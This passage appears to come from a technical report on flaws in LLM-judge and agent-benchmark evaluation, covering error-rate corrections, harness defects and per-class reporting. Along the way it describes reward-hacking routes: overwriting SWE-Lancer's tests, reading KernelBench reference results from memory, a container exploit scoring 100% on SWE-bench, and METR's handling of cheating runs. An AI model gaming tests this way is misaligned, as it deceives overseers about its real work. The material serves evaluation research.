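This estimate could be too low because the annotators also missed defects. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had found a real defect that the other had missed, and both may have missed other defects. The 80 rounds may also differ from the 220.

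An incident in the companion paper makes the notes look more credible. After the company tightened the confirmation rule, the agent often failed to place orders that customers had clearly confirmed. Zhang and colleagues report that this happened in roughly half of the rounds in the affected period, but that the judge's overall failure signal barely changed and only human review revealed the problem. Notes on confirmation and other guardrails appear in 105 of the 220 rounds (48%). If those rounds come from the affected period, many of the notes could be correct, but neither paper connects the notes to the incident.

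Comparing the notes with the 80 labelled rounds would give a first estimate of the notes' recall and false-alarm rate. Without that comparison, the logs show only that the judge's notes often mentioned a possible defect and that the gate did not use them.

### Correcting a reported defect rate

If an evaluator's error rates are known, one can estimate the true defect rate from the rate it reports. Epidemiologists have long done this for medical tests with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses recall and specificity, which is the share of sound runs that the evaluator passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate:

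True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the estimator from the relation that Collot and colleagues used to compare judges, in which the reported rate is the sum of detected defects and false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the formula, whose denominator is the factor TPR − FPR from that comparison.

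Suppose a gate reports defects in 5% of rounds, detects 22% of defective rounds and never raises a false alarm. Its specificity is then 1, and the formula gives:

(0.05 + 1 − 1) / (0.22 + 1 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.22 ≈ 23%

So the true rate would be more than four times the reported rate. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about false alarms. The table shows how it changes with that assumption when the reported rate and recall stay the same.

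| False-alarm rate | Estimated true defect rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.7% |
| 1% | 19.0% |
| 3% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms on sound rounds would account for all the reported defects. The uncertainty about recall matters just as much. Recall was 2 of 9 patterns, with a 95% interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. If there were no false alarms, the true defect rate would be 79% at the lower recall limit and 9% at the upper.

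Zhang and colleagues give a similar calculation for a reported rate of 10%. With a recall of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, they estimate a true rate of 29% to 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because they never measured the specificity and because their recall is a share of patterns, while the formula requires recall for single rounds or turns, in the same unit as the reported rate. A common pattern counts as caught in their recall even if the evaluator catches only one instance of it.

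The formula breaks down for a gate that detects no defects and raises no false alarms. Its recall is 0, its specificity is 1 and its reported rate is 0, so the result is:

(0 + 1 − 1) / (0 + 1 − 1) = 0 / 0

This is undefined because such a gate reports 0% whatever the agent does. Edwards and colleagues explain that the formula fails whenever a gate is equally likely to flag defective and sound cases, because the reported rate then does not depend on the true rate. The formula fails in this way for the ordering agent's gate on any defect that does not cause a crash, a missing reply or a failed hard-coded check.

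Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a gate reporting 0% can never place a limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is too strong if earlier human labels have shown that the gate's recall is above zero. If 20% of rounds were defective and a gate had an independent 22% chance of catching each defective round, it would flag none of 100 rounds only about 1% of the time. Flagging none would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 20% of rounds were defective. The ordering agent's gate is uninformative because its recall is zero.

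The formula can return impossible values. With a reported rate of 0%, a recall of 22% and a specificity of 95%, it gives a true rate of −29%. Edwards and colleagues take such values as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data. Here, a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate should have flagged at least some sound rounds, but this one flagged none.

The correction is more useful when the classifier's error rates have been measured, and it can be small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how many agent skills contain security vulnerabilities. In a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier detected 52 of 63 vulnerable ones (82.5%) and passed 129 of 137 benign ones (94.2%). Correcting for these errors raised the observed rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed vulnerabilities and the false alarms almost cancelled out.

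False alarms can also make the reported rate far too high. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's recall of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowers the rate to 2.4%. The standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without the virus.

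An LLM judge's error rates have to come from a calibration set, a group of runs that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from this set as well as from the test set. In one example, the judge recognises 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 labelled responses are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points if the test set is very large. It also recommends labelling a small pilot sample first to decide how many correct and incorrect responses to label after that.

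A weaker evaluator needs more labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the formula's denominator as Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The judge in Lee and colleagues' example has a J of 0.6, so a one-point error in the reported rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.7 points. A gate with 22% recall and no false alarms has a J of 0.22, so the same error shifts the corrected rate by 4.5 points.

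The correction also assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the calibration set and in the runs being evaluated. This assumption can fail when a judge detects some classes of defect better than others. Suppose a judge catches half of the defects visible in a single turn and none of those that span several turns, and that the calibration set contains equal numbers of both. Its measured recall is 25%. If 80% of the defects in the evaluated runs span several turns, its recall on those runs is 10%. With 20% of runs defective and no false alarms, the judge flags 2% of runs, and the formula corrects this to 8%, less than half the true rate. Calibrating each class separately would reveal the problem, but no correction can recover the number of defects that span several turns, because the judge's recall on them is zero.

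## Defects in the evaluation harness

The ordering agent's gate worked as its code specified, but its rules covered too little. Other harnesses contain outright errors, such as a task that no agent can complete or a parser that fails to detect a correct answer. These errors can raise or lower the score. Most affect one kind of task far more than the rest, so they are hard to see in the overall score.

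### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled known errors of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets.
- Outcome validity: the evaluator reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

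When either condition fails, an agent's score can be too high or too low. A shortcut lets an agent complete the task without the ability being tested, while a broken tool stops an agent that has the ability. A weak test passes unfinished work, and an overly narrow one rejects correct work.

Ten items on the checklist concern task validity, such as whether the harness clears old data before each task. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of check. If the evaluator searches the agent's reply for an expected phrase, one item is whether it would detect a "not" in front of that phrase. Another 13 concern reporting. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

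Each part's score is also an average of its items, with one point for each satisfied item, but a single failed item can matter more than all the others. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

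### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that can change a database. The evaluator compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, also searches the agent's messages for required text. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

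The do-nothing agent passed the tasks that require neither a change to the database nor any particular text. Zhu and colleagues describe these tasks as deliberately impossible requests. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and declines. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state, so it passes too.

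This defect raises scores on requests that an agent should refuse. An agent that crashed at the start of every conversation would pass all of them. An agent that does nothing scores 38%, and Zhu and colleagues' statement that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38% is true only of that agent. An agent that checks the policy and refuses correctly has earned its passes, so its score is not too high by that amount.

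Caban (2026) warns in *Measurement Without Validity* that several figures from the checklist paper cover less than the benchmark names suggest. The 38% covers only the airline tasks. The 28% figure for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, covers only its Chrome browser section. The 41% figure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is the share of the leaderboard that changed after researchers added tests, not the share of faulty problems.

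Even so, such figures are easy to misreport. Caban's table uses the airline figure in two rows labelled "τ-bench retail", although the do-nothing agent passed only 6% of retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues give the leaderboard figure for SWE-bench Verified as 24% in their introduction but as 40.9% in an appendix.

*τ²-Bench* (2025), the benchmark's successor, has the means to fix the do-nothing defect. Its criteria include database checks, required information, natural-language statements and required actions. Requiring an action, such as looking up the booking, would distinguish a reasoned refusal from inactivity. But *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the ordering agent's developers) found that many airline tasks do not use this check. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of these, no other check counts towards the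 score, so an agent that does nothing receives full marks. If the audit covered all 50 airline tasks, that is 46% of them, a larger share than in the original benchmark.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that a further revision, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The changes it describes affect the customer's instructions and the reference actions. An empty run could still pass a task whose reference solution changes no data, unless the task also checks a message or an action.

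### Errors in the task setup

Setup errors usually lower the score, because they make a task impossible or its answer key wrong. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists corrections to a benchmark of office work. Some tasks required the agent to assign a job to the person with the fewest or the most tasks, but the search tool returned at most five results, so the agent could not count everyone's tasks. The developers raised the limit to 200. A similar task asked for the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but its answer key left out people who had none. Both errors affected tasks that require counting across a whole list, so the resulting failures would have looked as if the agent could not count.

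Errors can also appear after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because live websites had changed. The broken tasks lowered the tested agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points. A team comparing a new run with an old baseline could easily mistake the drop for a regression in browsing.

Broken tasks tend to be among the hardest ones, since even a capable agent fails them. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted more than 80 benchmarks to a common harness. From 6,627 tasks, they kept 1,311 on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of attempts. After an automated review had narrowed these down, human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In all four tasks from one benchmark, GAIA2, the adapted version never triggered the simulated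 events that the evaluator was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. A developer who selects only difficult tasks to keep a benchmark challenging also increases its share of broken ones.

Comparing results before and after a repair shows how much a setup error can affect the result of a single task. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates in two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line.

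| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The zero for install-windows-3.11 was at least partly due to the benchmark. In overfull-hbox, a faulty build had raised the score. It left the evaluator without the correct answer to compare against, so the evaluator accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. Smaller changes, such as the one for query-optimize, may be due to chance.

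Sometimes the answer key accepts only one of several defensible answers. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows an upgrade to another cabin. It does not specify whether an agent may upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. Cao found seven airline tasks whose result depended on gaps like this. GPT-5 passed 60.0% of its attempts across all the airline tasks, but 32.1% on these seven and 64.5% on the rest. Two weaker models did only about 5 points worse on the seven than on the rest.

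GPT-5's 32-point difference probably overstates the effect of ambiguity. Cao confirmed a gap in the policy only on tasks with at least one failed attempt, which favours tasks with low pass rates. GPT-5 also made only 28 attempts on the seven tasks. But the case for a defect in the benchmark does not depend on that difference. τ³-bench revised all seven tasks without changing the policy text, and its answer key now permits the upgrade-then-change route in one task and forbids it in another.

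*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how to look for such tasks with a language model. The model receives the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key. It attributes the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably met the customer's request and failed mainly because of how the task was specified. This method examines only failed runs, so it could not have found the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed.

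### Data that carries over between runs

The slice-based test suite for the ordering agent had an error that caused failures in slices unrelated to the fault under test. Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke parts of the agent to see whether the suite would locate the damage, as described in the section on tracking regressions. They ran the suite several times without restarting the software, so orders that test cases placed in one run were still stored in the next. This caused test cases that read a customer's orders to fail.

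These slices failed after every deliberate fault, so they seemed to depend on whichever part the team had just broken. Zhang and colleagues found the leak only when they ran the suite twice without breaking anything and some slices still changed. They now build a fresh copy of the software for each pass.

The leak lowered the score for the tools that read stored data. Only 8 of the 238 cases test these tools, so even if all 8 failed, the overall pass rate would drop by only 3.4 points. The tools themselves were working, so testers could spend a long time looking for a fault in them without finding one.

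Running the suite twice was a good test for leaks because the suite calls no language model, so two identical runs should give identical results. For a live agent, some variation is normal. Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 questions twice with gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0, a setting intended to make a model's output repeatable. Correctness differed between the two runs on 34 questions, or 8%. With Mistral Large 3, it differed on 5 of 516.

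Data left in memory can also raise the score. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The harness runs the reference program and then the agent's program in the same process, so the agent's program can read the correct result from memory instead of calculating it, as Zhu and colleagues explain.

A similar problem arises when the agent and the evaluator share an environment. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The evaluators ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output as valid. Such a defect can raise the score in every class, so even reporting results for each class separately would not reveal it.

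### Answers that the parser misreads

Many evaluators search a reply for an expected string. Caban gives the example of a check for "Paris" as the capital of France, which accepts the reply "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Repeating the check does not expose the error, because the result is the same every time. Measures of agreement between judges do not expose it either, because the check is the only judge.

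Checks that only look for a piece of text in the agent's output raise the score on questions with short answers. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that output all the data on τ-bench. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than an agent that did nothing, because it also passed tasks where the only requirement was a piece of text from the database.

Parsers can lower the score too. Besides arithmetic, Adeniji and colleagues gave their agents chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules. When gpt-oss-20b requested several lookups at once, the software that served the model often failed to recognise the request and returned it as plain text, which ended the run. On the set without deliberate tool errors, the model's accuracy is 52% if these runs count as wrong answers and 97% if they are excluded.

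The 97% is probably closer to the model's ability, but it may be too high. It covers only 53% of the runs and excludes those in which the model asked for several values at once, presumably often on questions that needed them. Depending on how the model would have done on the excluded runs, its accuracy could be anywhere between 52% and 99%.

### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the agent's program. A strict test can reject a correct program because it differs from the original developer's solution. In one SWE-bench Pro task that Shi and colleagues reviewed, the tests required particular internal labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned. An agent can still pass such a test if it has memorised the original solution from its training data, so strict tests may favour agents that have memorised solutions over more skilled ones.

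SWE-bench Verified was supposed to avoid flawed tests. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 problems and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The benchmark's 500 problems came from those that passed. In February 2026, OpenAI nevertheless reported flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. It also estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.

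OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% defect rate does not apply to the whole of SWE-bench Verified. It corresponds to 82 defective problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rest of the benchmark may contain more, but problems that models usually solve are less likely to have tests that reject correct solutions.

Lenient tests have the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues describe a problem from seaborn, a Python charting library, that required handling missing values in two columns. The test covered only the case where both columns lacked values in the same rows, so an agent's solution passed even though it crashes when one column has more missing values than the other. In 2025, other researchers found that the tests for 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had accepted wrong solutions.

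KernelBench's tests had a similar weakness. They fed random numbers to the agent's program but never varied the shape of the data. Some tasks also had the same correct answer for every input tested. One task takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n shares that add up to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input can pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

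Zhang, Bai and colleagues searched systematically for lenient tests. They took correct solutions, damaged them slightly, for example by leaving out one required step, and ran each benchmark's evaluator on the damaged versions. The table shows some of the defects they confirmed.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | 33 tasks reject an empty run but accept at least one slightly wrong solution |
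| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | An LLM judge changes its verdict on identical input in 72 tasks and rejects a correct paraphrase in 47 |

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the evaluator caught an average of only 53% of the slightly wrong solutions. Accepting the rest raises scores on tasks with several steps, where an agent can do most of the work but omit one part. The 53% figure does not show how much scores rise, because real agents may rarely make the mistakes that the researchers constructed.

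Some evaluators in Agents' Last Exam have serious defects. One checks five totals after the agent has processed a set of customer transactions, but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even when the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grades a survival analysis by searching the program for certain patterns, and accepts a version that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

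Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that lenient errors are more common than strict ones, whereas OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found mainly strict tests. The choice of cases may explain the difference, since an audit of problems that agents fail will mostly find tests that reject correct work, while an audit built on wrong solutions will mostly find tests that accept them. Estimating the net effect on a score would require a random sample of both passed and failed runs.

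### Silent corrections in the trace

Evaluators that apply rules to the trace can misdescribe what the agent did. Adeniji and colleagues studied this by having eight models solve school arithmetic problems with a calculator, in up to 1,000 runs per model. The harness corrupted each calculator result with probability 0.15. It changed whole numbers by 1 or 2 or swapped two of their neighbouring digits, and shifted other numbers by 5%. The instructions included no warning that the calculator could be wrong.

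The first section introduced two of the detectors. The verification detector looks for a repeated calculation, and the propagation detector searches later steps for the wrong value and the right one.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 asked the calculator for 2 × 3 and got 5. The model used 6 in its next step and reached the correct final answer. It never repeated the calculation or mentioned the discrepancy. As in the first section's example, the propagation detector recorded a recovery and the verification detector recorded no check.

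Such silent corrections made up 85% of the decidable cases for Mistral Large 3, 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The true shares may be lower for models whose provider withholds part of their reasoning, because the withheld part may mention the error.

The verification rate can make very different models look alike. The detector found a repeated calculation in 6 of Mistral's runs and none of Llama 3.1's. But Mistral used the wrong value in 10% of the decidable cases, compared with 63% for Llama 3.1.

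Adeniji and colleagues sort the problems they found into seven classes.

| Issue | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot in a detector | The model corrects a value without repeating the calculation | Lowers the verification rate |
| Answer lost by the parser | Llama left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, 17 of which gave the right value elsewhere | Lowers accuracy |
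| Question that the trace cannot answer | Neither the wrong value nor the right one appears again | Depends on how analysts count undecided cases |
| Sensitivity to formatting | The detector reads "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, and so misses that the model reused a wrong 142 | Lowers the measured spread of errors |
| Component trusted without a check | The serving software returns tool calls as plain text | Lowers accuracy |
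| Uncertain rate | An identical second run gives a different result | Either direction |
| Censored run | A step limit ends the run before the agent answers | Lowers accuracy if the run counts as wrong |

Results on an easy task may also be a poor guide to results on a harder one. In the chemistry task, the models could not work out a molecule's energy themselves, and when a lookup returned a wrong value, they used it in 681 of 702 decidable cases. They also used 63.1% of wrong calculator results, up from 10.8% in arithmetic, and no model repeated a faulty calculation. The numbers and the size of the errors differed between the tasks, so the exact increase is uncertain. An average verification rate over both tasks would hide that the checks disappeared in chemistry, where the models were least able to notice errors.

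### Why 83% agreement gives a kappa of 0.29

One of the researchers read the pilot runs and compared their own judgments with the detectors' results. On verification, the reviewer and the detector agreed in 67 of 81 runs (83%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.29. Adeniji and colleagues report enough counts to reconstruct the comparison.

| | Detector: check | Detector: no check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
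| Reviewer: check | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Reviewer: no check | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 16 | 65 | 81 |

If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would say "check" in (6/81) × (16/81) = 1.5% of runs and "no check" in (75/81) × (65/81) = 74.3%. Chance alone would therefore produce 75.8% agreement. Kappa is the excess over that level, divided by the largest possible excess:

Kappa = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.29

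A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer in 75 of 81 runs, or 93%, but its kappa would have been zero. The real detector found 4 of the 6 genuine checks, but only 4 of its 16 reports were correct.

All 12 false reports occurred because the detector treats any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model is stuck in a loop. Nemotron, which often loops, accounts for 10 of the 14 disagreements. In the larger study, the detector also reported checks in more of Nemotron's runs (278) than any other model's. The rule raises the verification rate for models that loop and lowers it for models that correct errors silently.

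Agreement might have been even lower under stricter conditions, because the reviewer chose the runs, could see the automatic labels, and often confirmed all of a run's labels in one step. But the detector explains only part of the disagreement. The two blind annotators in the first section also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other, so a better rule would first need a clearer definition of a check.

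### Which runs count

A run is censored if something stops it before the agent finishes. Nemotron answered correctly in 83.1% of all its arithmetic runs but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. Of the runs without an answer, 79 reached the step limit and 49 stopped without giving one. Counting these runs as wrong treats every interruption as a lack of ability. Leaving them out assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it runs out of steps mainly on hard problems.

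Whether a censored run should count depends partly on what caused the interruption. Of Mistral's 1,000 runs, 340 ended in a server error, usually because the harness required a tool call on the first turn and the model returned prose. Adeniji and colleagues attribute these errors to the interaction between the harness and the server, and exclude the runs. Mistral's accuracy is 87.0% without them and would be about 57% if they counted as failures.

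The choice of denominator can also distort the results of a benchmark audit. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that 6 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks accept a defective output. But they could test only 33 of the 66, because the others did not work properly in their environment, so the rate among tested tasks is 18% rather than 9%.

Comparing runs that had a calculator error with runs that had none can overstate how much an error hurts accuracy, because an agent that struggles makes more calls and so encounters more errors. For Nemotron, this comparison suggests a loss of about 26 points. Adeniji and colleagues instead compared runs by whether the first call was faulty, which is random, and found a loss of 8.4 points.

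When a model passes a task by cheating, evaluators must decide whether to count the run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

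An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the success rates crosses 50%. If the odds of success fall by 40% each time the task length doubles, the horizon is about 9, 24 or 51 hours, respectively. Switching from the strictest rule to the most lenient raises the success rate by 30 points and the horizon more than fivefold. If the horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the test, the estimate is also an extrapolation.

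Counting runs with cheating as failures best measures how often the agent delivers honest work. Excluding those runs is meant to measure what the agent could do without cheating, but it overestimates this if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent can satisfy the scoring program, whether or not it did the task.

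## Reporting results by class

Evaluator blind spots and harness defects both tend to affect one kind of case far more than the rest. A per-class report gives each class its own row, with the counts behind each rate, so readers can see these failures directly. It needs more labelled cases than a single score does, and people can easily overinterpret results for a small class.

### Building the table

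The team should choose the classes before it runs the test. If it chooses them afterwards, it can merge classes until a weak result disappears, or try groupings until one looks alarming. A remainder class, like the one in TRAIL's taxonomy, holds defects that fit no other class. If it grows, the list of classes is probably incomplete.

The example below uses the confusion matrix from the first section and adds a class, "unsafe order", that has no cases in the test set.

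| Class | Support | Detected | Recall (95% interval) | Flagged | Precision (95% interval) | Weight in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 80 | 79 | 98.8% (93.3–99.8%) | 90 | 87.8% (79.4–93.0%) | 80% |
| Wrong tool | 12 | 8 | 66.7% (39.1–86.2%) | 10 | 80.0% (49.0–94.3%) | 12% |
| Lost context | 8 | 0 | 0% (0–32.4%) | 0 | Undefined | 8% |
| Unsafe order | 0 | – | Not tested | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
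| Accuracy | 100 | 87 | 87.0% (79.0–92.2%) | – | – | 100% |

Accuracy is still 87% because missing every lost-context run lowers it by only 8 points, as the last column shows. Macro recall, which weights the three tested classes equally, is 55.1%. If "unsafe order" counted as a fourth class, macro recall could be anywhere from 41.4% to 66.4%.

The confusion matrix belongs beside this table because recall does not show which labels the missed cases received. The evaluator passed seven of the eight lost-context runs as sound and labelled the other "wrong tool". If it had labelled all eight "wrong tool", recall would still be zero, but a developer would have seen eight failures to investigate.

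Reporting the number of detections lets readers check the rates. The hip-fracture results of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list 38 subtle fractures and a sensitivity of 0.900 for them, but no whole number of detections out of 38 gives that rate. Detecting 34 would give 0.895, and detecting 35 would give 0.921. The rates may come from a different set of images than the counts, but readers can't tell without the number of detections.

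Opitz recommends reporting recall for every class when there are few classes. When there are many, he suggests giving the variance across classes along with the macro average. Software may not produce per-class figures unless the user asks for them. The scikit-learn function that computes precision, recall, F1 and support used to return them for every class by default. From version 1.12, it returns them for a single class by default.

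### When annotators disagree

Every figure in the table depends on the human labels being correct, but the two annotators who reviewed 80 rounds of the ordering agent disagreed on some of them. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, with 8 in common. An evaluator that agreed with the first annotator on every round would have a precision of 53% (8 of 15) and a recall of 89% (8 of 9) when scored against the second. If it agreed with the second annotator and was scored against the first, its precision would be 89% and its recall 53%.

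Label quality can also vary between classes. In the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, 92% of the images in which a radiologist saw a fracture were originally labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. A model that recognised every case of the disease would therefore appear to raise a false alarm on 40% of them.

Reporting the annotators' agreement for each class would help readers see which recall figures are unreliable. If agreement on a class is poor, its definition needs work before its recall is informative. Merging the class with a neighbouring one often raises agreement, but the merged row can no longer show a failure on just one of the two.

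### Classes without cases

The test suite for the ordering agent's components records an empty slice as null, and 4 of its 23 slices are empty. Zhang and colleagues print the number of empty slices on every run and treat it as a measure of the suite's quality.

One of the four empty slices covers routing, the agent's choice of tools. The agent often ignored a clear confirmation when it should have called the tool that creates an order, which is a routing failure. Reporting 100% for routing would have been falsely reassuring, whereas reporting null correctly marked the risk. However, reporting null could not have revealed the failure itself, and the suite lets a change through if an empty slice stays empty.

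The rule is also easy to satisfy, since a slice counts as covered with a single case. The slice for language settings has one case and the slice for health rules has three. Zhang and colleagues flag both as too small and note that a rate of 100% on them "carries almost no statistical content". Their claim that removing tests can never raise the headline rate is too strong, because if one of a slice's eleven cases fails, deleting it brings the rate back to 100%. Only deleting all eleven produces a null. Comparing the number of cases in each slice with the previous version would expose the deletion.

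Common software can report a recall of zero for a class with no cases, which lowers macro recall. In an example from scikit-learn's *classification_report*, all three cases belong to class 1, and the classifier detects two of them, so recall for that class is 0.67. The user has also asked for classes 2 and 3, which have no cases. The table gives each of these a recall of 0.00, so macro recall is 0.22.

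The treatment of a class with no test cases can vary even within one library. Suppose an evaluator has a recall of 90% on class A and 70% on class B, and the test set has no cases of class C. One of the missed runs may have been labeled C. The table shows the resulting macro recall when the user has not supplied a list of classes.

| Function and setting | Wrong label is C | Wrong label is not C |
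|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, recall, default | 53% | 80% |
| scikit-learn, recall, undefined values set to 1 | 87% | 80% |
| scikit-learn, recall, undefined values set to "not a number" | 80% | 80% |
| scikit-learn, balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| PyTorch, recall, macro average | 53% | 80% |

One label lowers the default result by 27 points, although the evaluator detects as many defects as before. scikit-learn's *recall_score* takes its classes from both the true and the assigned labels, so a single run labelled C adds that class with a recall of zero. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.MulticlassRecall* has the same effect, because it sets recall to zero for a class without true cases and leaves the class out of the macro average only if nothing was labelled as that class either.

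The balanced accuracy function is supposed to compute the same mean of recalls, but its code (copied on GitVerse) drops classes without true cases and raises a warning. In a GitHub discussion, Sebastiani asked scikit-learn's developers to define the result in this case, since counting the empty class's recall as 1 gives a different score from ignoring the class. He proposed a measure that equals balanced accuracy when every class has true cases and is still defined when one has none.

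The safest choice for a per-class report is to supply the full list of classes, set undefined values to "not a number" and print them as "not tested". The average then covers only the tested classes, so the report needs to state how many there were. This setting also leaves undefined precision out of the average, so macro precision in the specimen table would omit "lost context", even though that class was tested and the evaluator always misses it.

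### How many cases a class needs

The simplest confidence interval for a rate estimates the standard error from the observed rate. If the evaluator detects none of the cases, the estimated error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether there were 3 cases or 3,000. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. It contains every rate r for which the observed rate p lies within z standard errors of r, with the standard error calculated from r:

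|p − r| ≤ z × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for r gives the limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no detections, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For the eight lost-context runs, the upper limit is 3.84/11.84, or 32.4%.

A zero also allows an exact calculation. An evaluator with recall r misses n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest recall that the result does not exclude at 95% confidence:

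r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To exclude a recall of 10%, a team needs 29 cases without a detection, because the chance of missing every case at that recall is 5.2% for 28 cases (0.9²⁸) and 4.7% for 29 (0.9²⁹).

| Cases, none detected | Highest recall not excluded | Rule of three | Wilson upper limit |
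|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% | 43.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 27.8% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The Wilson limit is usually higher because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error between its two ends, while the exact calculation puts all of it on one side. With 29 cases, the Wilson interval still includes a recall of 10%, and a team using it would need 35 cases to exclude that value.

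MiniMax M3 found none of ten concurrency flaws, which by the exact calculation rules out a recall above 26%. If CR-Bench contained five memory bugs and an agent found none of them, the same calculation would rule out only a recall above 45%.

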